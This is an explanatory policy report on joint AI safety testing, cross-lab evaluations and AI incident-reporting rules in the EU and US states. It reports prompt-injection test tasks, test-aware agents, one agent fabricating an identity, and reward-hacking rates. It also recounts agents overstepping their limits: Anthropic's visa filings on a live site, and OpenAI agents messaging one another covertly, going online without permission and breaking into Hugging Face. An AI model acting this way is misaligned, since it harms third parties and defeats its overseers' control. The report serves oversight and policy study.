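The third exercise tested agents. The Network published the results in July 2025, when its members met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led one on cybersecurity. The paper lists every member except the US as a participant, although the cybersecurity tests used software from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

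In Singapore's strand, two models acted as agents. Model A was a large closed model and Model B a smaller open-weight one; the Network kept their names secret. Each agent received a task and a choice of simulated tools, planned its steps, called the tools it wanted and gave a final answer. The testers took most of their 156 tasks from seven public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. Participants then translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tasks covered three situations:

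- A malicious user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes only if it refuses outright.
- An honest user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent reads contains an instruction from an attacker, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. Such an instruction is called a prompt injection. The agent passes if the attack doesn't work, but fails if it refuses the user's own request.
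- An honest user gives an unclear or unwittingly risky instruction, such as to post several tweets, one of which contains a password. The agent passes if it asks for clarification or completes the task without doing harm. Only the tests for leaks included this situation.

Human annotators read the transcripts and judged whether the model passed each task. The official score is the share of tasks passed. Model A passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. Model B passed between 14% and 35%, with a mean of 23%. The table shows results for four of the nine languages.

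| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |

Model A did best in English, but Model B did not, and Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages. The sample is also small, with each score based on a single run of 156 tasks. If Model A's English and Farsi scores came from independent samples, the ten-point gap between them would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance alone could explain it.

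An agent could get a low score without doing anything dangerous. In English, the agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks, often because they couldn't use the tools, and the scoring rules could count that as a failure. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Canada's annotators found that both models resisted injected instructions better in Farsi than in English. They attributed this to the models being worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected the models to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

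The earlier tests used conversations instead of agents, and the best pass rates reached about 99%. In the third exercise, the best combinations of model and risk reached only 60–70%. Seah and colleagues read this as a sign that agents are harder to make safe, but only a tentative one, because the models, topics and amounts of data differed. The failures with tools are another reason for caution.

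Two other models, C and D, graded the same transcripts, because human grading is slow and institutes want to automate it. Model C disagreed with the human verdict in 23% of cases on average, and Model D in 28%. The automated judges were too lenient in most languages. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. But in Mandarin, both judges were stricter than the human annotators.

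Disagreement on that scale can change a result substantially. Suppose people pass 46% of an agent's transcripts. A judge that disagrees with them on 23% of the transcripts could report a pass rate anywhere from 23% to 69%, depending on the direction of its errors. Human annotators also disagreed with each other about some transcripts, for instance over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymizing it.

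### The third exercise: hacking, and how far settings matter

The cybersecurity strand used two open models, E and F, and two public sets of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the agent has to exploit a security flaw to find a hidden string of text. Cybench has 40 puzzles of professional difficulty, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier. As a baseline, agents made ten attempts at each puzzle and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) per attempt. UK AISI, the AI Office and Australia then changed one setting at a time to see how the scores changed.

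| What the testers changed | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Puzzle set, from Intercode to Cybench | Model E's success rate fell from 67.5% to 10.5%, Model F's from 56.5% to 8.2% |
| Temperature (randomness of the model's output), from 0.55 to 1.15 | On Intercode, Model E's score fell by 39%; Model F's success rate hardly changed |
| Instructions, with more guidance on reasoning | On Intercode, Model E lost about 5 points and Model F between 1 and 6 |
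| Tools, without direct access to Python or the command line | Slightly lower scores, but far more tokens used |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost none |

A statistical model that allowed for differences between puzzles confirmed the effects of the puzzle set and of temperature on Model E. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. The agents usually worked around a missing tool, for example by running Python from the command line. The exercise therefore only partly supports the earlier lesson about small changes in method. Some settings made little difference, while others mattered a great deal for one model and hardly at all for the other. Testers could not have known in advance which settings would matter.

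Doubling Model E's token budget barely raised its score on Cybench, because the model tended to repeat a plan that had already failed. Testers could easily blame the token limit by mistake, since Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Model F more often gave up early.

The report also mixes up two models. Its statistical analysis shows Model E getting worse as temperature rises, but its closing recommendations name Model F, and UK AISI repeats the mistake in its summary. Because the models are anonymous, an outsider can't check the claim by rerunning the test.

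Comparisons also depend on how testers count repeated attempts. Models E and F each had a mix of successes and failures over ten attempts on about half of the Intercode puzzles (49% for Model E and 57% for Model F). An agent with a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt scores 20% if testers average over attempts, but about 89% (1 − 0.8^10) if one success in ten is enough and the attempts are independent. If two institutes each published a different one of these figures, they would appear to disagree about the same agent. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the lower one to an attacker who will be caught after the first failure.

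Some of the puzzles were faulty. The instructions for one gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which made four of ten attempts fail. Another required a download that the test environment apparently blocked, and both agents failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Seah and colleagues think more capable models would have got past many of these obstacles, but the scores may still understate what the two agents could do.

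This appears to be the Network's latest joint exercise. Members have since worked on written guidance and completed their first best-practice document around a 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping logs. Members plan further guidance on agents.

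### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and both published their results on 27 August. They wanted to find problems their own tests had missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI called this the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*).

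OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to versions of their models with reduced safeguards, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (2025). Each company applied its own internal tests to the other's models, according to SQ Magazine, rather than agreeing on a common set as the Network had done. Anthropic looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, as Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* describes. OpenAI's testing included hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards).

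*OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing* describes sharp differences in how the two companies' models handled hallucinations and refusals. It also describes sycophantic answers from both companies' models that reinforced harmful behaviour. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will make fewer false statements but also answer fewer questions. Which company's model looks better therefore depends on whether the test penalises refusals, and each company had designed its tests with its own models in mind.

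The exercise showed that competitors could cooperate on testing. They published their results even though, according to SQ Magazine, Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over violations of its terms of service. But each company decided what to publish, and the models tested were already on the market.

### Musk's proposal and the response to it

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wants rivals to test one another's models before release. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, in an interview published in July 2026, he suggested giving competitors a week or two of early access, with the government acting only if a company did not solve a reported problem. He made the case again in September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, naming xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three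 or four" leading Chinese companies as participants in the testing, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026) describes a scheme in which each developer would let its rivals query an upcoming model through the kind of interface business customers use. The rivals would run their own tests, such as checking whether the model helps with biological or nuclear weapons or deliberately deceives. If the developer didn't fix a problem, the rivals could warn the public. Musk expects the threat of civil or criminal claims to discourage developers from ignoring such warnings. A developer that released a model despite a rival's public warning would find it hard to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

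Testing by competitors is useful because they have expertise and computing power that many outside evaluators lack. But a company might exaggerate a minor flaw to spoil a rival's launch, or keep quiet about a serious one in the hope that the rival will do the same next time. A week or two is also a short time for testing, since the EU's Code of Practice considers 20 working days suitable for most external tests.

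No developer appears to have acted on the proposal. Musk said in September that xAI's rivals had not accepted it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that xAI had not joined as of July, exchange information about threats but do not share unreleased models with one another.

The nearest equivalent is a possible agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic, which the companies began discussing before Musk's September speech. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks. The two companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding contract earlier in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, a Taiwanese account of that report. The contract would cover only commercial models, so neither company would see the other's unreleased work. Both would promise not to keep the other's data.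 That promise matters to the company being tested, because a rival could use its answers for training, and possibly also to the tester, because its questions pass through the other company's servers.

It is unclear whether the companies signed, and neither has commented. Rai wrote in September that the terms might still change (*OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, 2026), and Fladgate described the negotiations as continuing in late October. OpenAI had also said in mid-September that it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

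Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed that a neutral standards body test models instead. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the industry would fund the body and the US government would oversee it. Testing before release would be voluntary at first and might later become mandatory. The body would have less reason than a competitor to sabotage a launch, but it would depend on the companies for its money.

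### What joint testing adds, and where it fails

The clearest benefit of the Network's exercises is that several countries can share work that none of them could easily do alone. Testing two agents on 156 tasks in nine languages produced 2,808 transcripts, and a fluent speaker had to judge the set for each language. Each participant annotated transcripts in one to three languages. Participants also caught problems that an English-speaking team would probably have missed, such as tools that stopped working when a translator changed a name in the task but not in the code.

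Common methods also make results comparable, although a single outside tester can achieve this without formal cooperation. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, runs the same tests on many developers' products and publishes the results. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a late-2026 comparison in which Gray Swan measured how often models exploited a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences that large are unlikely to come from small variations in settings. However, two other Google models did best at resisting prompt injection, so customers can't use such results to produce a single ranking of companies.

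Shared tests make results comparable, but a mistake in a test affects every institute that uses it. Everyone who ran the Intercode puzzle with the wrong file name would have recorded the same false failures, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. Cross-testing of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic did avoids some of these errors, since each company brings tests that the other hasn't designed its model around, but it gives up comparability. A sensible programme would use both approaches, with a common set of tests for comparison and additional tests chosen by each participant.

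Neither method solves the problem of models that recognise a test. In the English transcripts of the third exercise, annotators noticed at least two cases for Model A and five for Model B in which the agent seemed aware of being in a simulation. One agent created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while remarking that people should use such simulations responsibly. It may have complied only because it treated the exercise as a game, or it might have done the same for a real fraudster. More realistic tools would help, but if several institutes use the same artificial tools, their tests will all contain the same clue.

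Shared tests also leak more easily. Most of the tasks in the third exercise came from public benchmarks, which may end up in the training data of later models. A model could then refuse the known fraud tasks but still comply with new ones, or solve a hacking puzzle because it has seen the answer. UK AISI reports that Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and method but keeping dangerous datasets and successful jailbreaks secret. Secrecy protects the test, but it prevents outsiders from finding errors like the wrong file name. The Network could share private tasks only among its members, though each additional member makes a leak more likely.

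Joint test results also go out of date quickly. The 2025 cross-evaluation left out GPT-5 because OpenAI hadn't released it yet, but it was on the market by the time the two companies published. The Network's figure of about 10% on Cybench comes from two open models available by mid-2025, so it doesn't show what the agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later could do. The lessons about methods should stay useful longer than the scores. A single tester with a standing set of tests can probably keep information about particular models more current than nine governments that first have to agree on details such as how to translate a tool's name.

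## Which AI incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

Testing cannot catch every failure before a model's release, and some failures happen during testing. Laws in the EU and several US states therefore require developers to report the most serious failures to a public authority. Most of these duties apply only after someone has been hurt or an essential service has broken down. The broadest definition of an incident comes from voluntary US federal guidance, and it also covers close calls and events inside a developer's own systems.

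### What counts as an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly high-income countries, offers governments everywhere a benchmark definition of an "AI incident", but the definition creates no duty to report anything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the definition covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure such as power grids, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Most of these harms have no minimum size, so minor property damage could qualify.

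The EU AI Act has a similar list for its "serious incident" but sets a higher bar. An incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "irreversible" excludes many incidents. For example, a two-day power cut that leaves no permanent damage may be serious without meeting the test.

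California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which has four branches:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The statute reserves this term for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few listed ways, such as by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
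- The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the branch on deception applies before anyone has suffered harm. It is also the one developers are most likely to dispute, because someone has to judge how much a particular deception increases the risk of a catastrophe.

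New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition of a "safety incident", tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final amended version adopts California's term and definition instead. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 uses essentially the same definition, and that none of the known cases of agents breaking out of their test environments had clearly met that definition.

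On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published guidance that takes a different approach. They were the standards agency NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology), the intelligence agency NSA (National Security Agency) and the cyber defence agency CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" by what the AI agent did, whether or not anyone was harmed. The agent must have taken significant uninstructed actions that compromised the limits its operator had set, either on the task or to preserve human oversight. These limits can be implicit. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

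Many control incidents would also be cybersecurity incidents, but the two categories differ. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target, while in a control incident an AI system is the source. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment through its employer's own account has caused a control incident without hacking anything. An Anthropic model probably also caused a control incident without hacking when its practice form failed to load and it filed 20 visa applications on a live government website. Hoefer (2026) uses this episode as an illustration in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

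The table compares how the definitions treat three kinds of event.

| Definition | Harm that has not happened | Training, testing and internal use | Acts prompted by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: AI incident | Left out | Covered if harm results | Covered if harm results |
| EU: serious incident | Left out | Disputed | Covered if harm results |
| California and New York: critical safety incident | Only deception that raises catastrophic risk | Covered, except deception in a test designed to provoke it | Partly covered, for example if stolen weights lead to an injury |
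| US guidance: control incident | Covered | Covered | Left out |
| US guidance: near-miss | Covered | Covered | Left out |

Leaving out harmless events discards most of the evidence about a recurring fault. Suppose that one in 50 agent escapes of a certain kind injures somebody, and that five developers have ten such escapes each. If only injuries trigger a report, an authority can expect a single report from the 50 escapes. It would have no way of knowing that all five developers had the same weakness. (The figures are invented.)

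The federal agencies exclude acts that an attacker prompted because these are a different kind of failure. If an agent transfers money because a criminal hid an instruction in a web page, the developer needs better defences against such attacks, but if no attacker prompted the transfer, the problem lies in the agent's training or controls. The distinction is sensible for analysis but hard to use for deciding whether to report an incident, because a developer may need to study the logs for days to find out whether an attacker was involved.

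### Recipients, deadlines and contents

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for developers who follow it. Their first report is due within 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

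A dash in the table marks a point on which neither Sidhu and colleagues nor Fischer and Presta describe New York's rules.

| Regime | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Report contents | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model and its role, the developer's response; later, a root-cause analysis | The Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
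| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger to life, an appropriate authority such as the police | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model | Exempt from the state's public-records law |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | — | — |
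| US key practices (voluntary) | Control incident or near-miss | AI centres at NIST and the NSA | None in days | The agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them | No provision on legal privilege |

From the beginning of 2027, Illinois also allows 72 hours. A developer that operates in all three states will in practice have to meet the 72-hour limit, since the definitions are nearly the same.

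A short deadline produces a report with little detail, because a developer can rarely explain a failure within two or three days. The Code therefore splits the report into stages. The first states what the developer knows, updates follow at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. Under SB 53, a developer can amend its first report but does not have to, so California's authorities may learn of an incident quickly but never learn its cause.

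The Code sets a five-day period for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident does not include. Fischer and Presta point out that the European Commission has counted such breaches as serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance. A company that signed the Code has agreed to report a breach even if it caused no injury, lasting disruption or serious damage, while one that did not sign could argue that the Act does not require this.

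Article 73 of the Act separately requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them, to report serious incidents. The definition of a serious incident is the same, and the deadlines are 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. One accident can therefore lead to two reports, one from the model's developer and one from the firm that built the product.

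All these periods depend on what the developer knows. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, and the Code's periods run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A company with poor monitoring can therefore report very late without missing a deadline. The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to keep monitoring models after release, including by gathering user feedback and information about breaches (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Global AI Governance Overview*). Automated monitoring alone would miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. When harms are spread thinly over many users, the people affected may be the only ones able to notice.

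### A hospital outage under each regime

A hypothetical case shows how much the regimes differ. A hospital group uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to maintain its computer network. In the early hours of Monday 1 March 2027, a technician tells the agent to delete old log files and leave the backups alone. To free more space, the agent also deletes the network's configuration files and their backups. The hospitals lose access to patient records, postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere.

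The developer learns of its model's role at 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March. Staff rebuild the network by Friday 5 March. At 9 a.m. on Monday 8 March, the hospital group tells the developer that a patient died in an ambulance diverted to a more distant hospital. For simplicity, the example assumes that every regime applies to the developer and to all of these events.

| Regime | Status on 2 March | Status on 8 March | Latest date for a first report |
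|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | AI incident | AI incident | None |
| EU, under the Code | Serious incident if the disruption is irreversible | Serious incident because of the death | 4 March if the disruption is irreversible; otherwise 18 March |
| California | Not reportable | Reportable if a loss of control caused the death | 23 March |
| New York | Not reportable | Same as in California | 11 March, 9 a.m. |
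| US key practices | Control incident | Control incident | None |

The EU's two-day limit expires on Thursday 4 March, while the network is still down. Nobody can yet say whether the disruption is irreversible, so a cautious developer would file a report and correct it later. A less cautious one could wait, see the network return on Friday, and conclude that it had no irreversible disruption to report. It might still have to report by 17 March if the destroyed files amount to serious harm to property. The death makes the incident reportable regardless, because the Act covers deaths that an incident leads to indirectly.

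California's definition gives the developer more room to argue. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, nobody stole the model's weights, and the agent did not deceive its developer. The incident could therefore qualify only as a loss of control, a term that SB 53 does not define. The developer could argue that the agent had valid permission to delete files and merely used it badly. It could also argue that the longer ambulance journey caused the death, since SB 53 covers a loss of control "causing" death and lacks the EU's phrase about indirect effects.

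The 24-hour rule, the fastest deadline in any of these laws, would not have helped the patients either. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. On 2 March the hospitals' patients were in danger, but under the loss-of-control branch the outage would not count as a critical safety incident until it had injured someone, so the deadline did not yet apply.

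Small changes to the story would change how the rules apply. If the agent had read a file in which a criminal had planted the instruction to delete the backups, the event would no longer be a control incident under the US guidance. The EU deadlines for the outage and the death would stay the same, and the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches would probably also apply. If the technician had noticed the command and cancelled it in time, the event would be a near-miss, and neither the EU nor the state laws would require a report, even though the agent would have shown the same fault.

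### The reporting stage of the US key practices

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it can also apply to deployers. Its ten practices are grouped into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The last three practices make up the reporting stage, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* stresses that they apply throughout an incident, not only at its end.

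The developer first coordinates with the affected parties. It notifies everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including those whose systems the agent only passed through to reach others. It gives their security teams a timeline and transcripts of what the agent did. It also shares lessons with the other companies involved, such as the evaluator that ran the test or the firm that supplied the computers. The definitions in SB 53 and the AI Act would not require a developer to do this for a company whose server its agent used to reach another system without causing lasting damage.

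Next, the developer notifies the government. It first meets its legal obligations, which may include reporting a cybersecurity incident to CISA. It can then voluntarily send further information about control incidents and near-misses to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. An ordinary cybersecurity report might record only that someone entered a server with a stolen password, so other developers would not learn from it that an agent had searched for the password.

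The last practice is to inform the public "as early as feasible", where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Neither this summary nor National Law Review's gives a deadline in days for any of the three practices.

A useful report depends on evidence the developer collected earlier, and much of the guidance is about what to collect. Developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, copies of the model from the time of the incident, and records of actions that the agent attempted but a safeguard blocked. People should verify the key facts. If the developer also uses AI to check them, the model should come from a different family than the one that misbehaved, presumably because a closely related model could share its faults or conceal its misbehavior.

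The guidance has no common severity scale yet. NIST, NSA and CISA suggest that organisations set their own criteria, and they list incident severity scores as an area for future work. Without a shared scale, one developer may report every blocked network request as a near-miss while another reports only full escapes, so comparing the number of reports would not show which company has the safer agents. NIST also plans to revise its general incident-response guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

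Voluntary guidance can still acquire some legal force. National Law Review expects the ten practices to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That seems plausible, since courts have few other documents to consult when deciding what a careful developer would have done. But the legal risk also gives companies a reason to write less. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff as to another developer. The guidance does not address legal privilege, which lets a company keep some communications with its lawyers out of court.

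The government's capacity to use the reports is also doubtful. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a report of an embarrassing near-miss would want to know who else will read it.

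### What the White House task force has designed

The Trump administration has also said that reporting is compulsory, but it has been slow to explain what that means. On 4 October 2026, President Trump established the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Within a week, after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents and repair the harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) treated this as a mandate in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Stan (2026) quoted the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

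The legal basis for a mandate is unclear. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts by their agents. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton said in mid-October that a timely and comprehensive reporting process was a central priority and that the task force was considering mandatory requirements. The task force's recommendations to the president are due within 120 days, which puts them in February 2027.

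At the task force's first formal meeting, its vice chair, the senior defence official Emil Michael, was given the job of designing the process. Hoefer notes that the task force covers more than the three agencies do, because it is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks as well as agents that exceed their limits. A single form for all of these would need a question about whether an attacker was involved, since the agencies' definition depends on this.

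At a meeting on 12 November, Michael reported progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force also discussed legal protection for those who report, a milder approach than the threats of October, but accounts differ on who would be protected. CNA describes options to help operators of critical infrastructure come forward without fear of legal consequences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of a Bloomberg story, says officials wanted to encourage AI companies to report and urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension.

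The companies met administration officials again around the beginning of December. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* lists commitments concerning the White House Accord. The companies will set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and they want the committee overseeing this work to meet by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments covers what a developer must report or when. For now, one part of the US government instructs US developers to report "immediately", and another provides a voluntary definition of what to report.

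### How rare reporting duties are

Few jurisdictions outside the EU and the United States have a reporting duty written specifically for AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, that have no frontier developer of their own but matter as markets or rule-makers. The researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft legislation as they stood on 30 July 2026. They split these texts into individual provisions and recorded a confirmed absence where they had looked for a provision and found none.

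Eleven of the twenty had at least one provision in each of the study's four areas, which are risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. Only five had more than one provision in every area. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, so most have little legal force.

Where reporting duties exist, governments have mostly borrowed them from older regimes, and they fall on companies those regimes already regulated. These are usually businesses that use or sell AI products, not the developer of the underlying model. In such a country, the hospital group in the invented case might have to report its outage to a regulator, while the model's developer would have no duty to report anything. The regulator would then learn that one hospital group had lost its network, but not that forty others were running the same model.

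Schwab and colleagues also found that both SB 53 and the EU rules have three gaps that earlier research had identified. Developers have no duty to report near-misses. A company cannot escalate a case on the ground that the harm would be irreversible. Neither set of rules provides a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count. If a model gave the same slightly wrong dose in 300 clinics and each error made one patient mildly ill, neither the developer nor any of the clinics would have a serious incident to report.

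## Did reporting work in the incidents of 2026?

The reporting duties in California and the EU had their first serious test in the summer of 2026, and they contributed little to what the public learned. Instead, companies published accounts of their own failures, a victim announced a break-in, and researchers found traces of AI agents on public websites. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, concludes that current rules don't reliably make developers report such incidents, and don't reliably lead to independent investigations or improvements across the industry.

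### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, on 16 July, and said it suspected an AI agent acting on its own. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI didn't yet know that the intruders were its own agents.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff found Hugging Face access credentials on 20 July among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of a break-in at Hugging Face. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identified this exchange as the moment OpenAI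 learned that it was responsible for the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in but not who, while OpenAI knew that its agents had collected credentials but not that they had used them in this attack. Once the two companies shared their evidence, they established within a day that OpenAI's agents were behind the break-in. If they had exchanged technical details on 17 July, they might have established this three days earlier.

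OpenAI also missed several chances to prevent the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were doing the same, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a server, responders found that someone had taken control of it, and they shut it down. The leaders handling that incident didn't understand why the messages mattered. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by 11 July agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

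These earlier events would probably have counted as control incidents, or at least near-misses, under the federal guidance that appeared in October. No law clearly required OpenAI to report them to anyone. Writing a report for an outside body might have led someone to connect the June alert with what the other team saw in May. The report still might not have stopped the attack, since the break-in came only two weeks after the June alert.

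### What the authorities learned

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told them of its role in the breach, and Anthropic of its own incident, before either became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could only start enforcing the rules two days later.

The Commission had early notice, but in the autumn it judged the companies' voluntary information insufficient and demanded more, including details of external evaluations and of how the companies monitor their models (Hardwareluxx, *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing Euronews). The dispute over whether the Act covers testing also affects the duty to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may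 not be.

California officials took the opposite view of the state's law, SB 53. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

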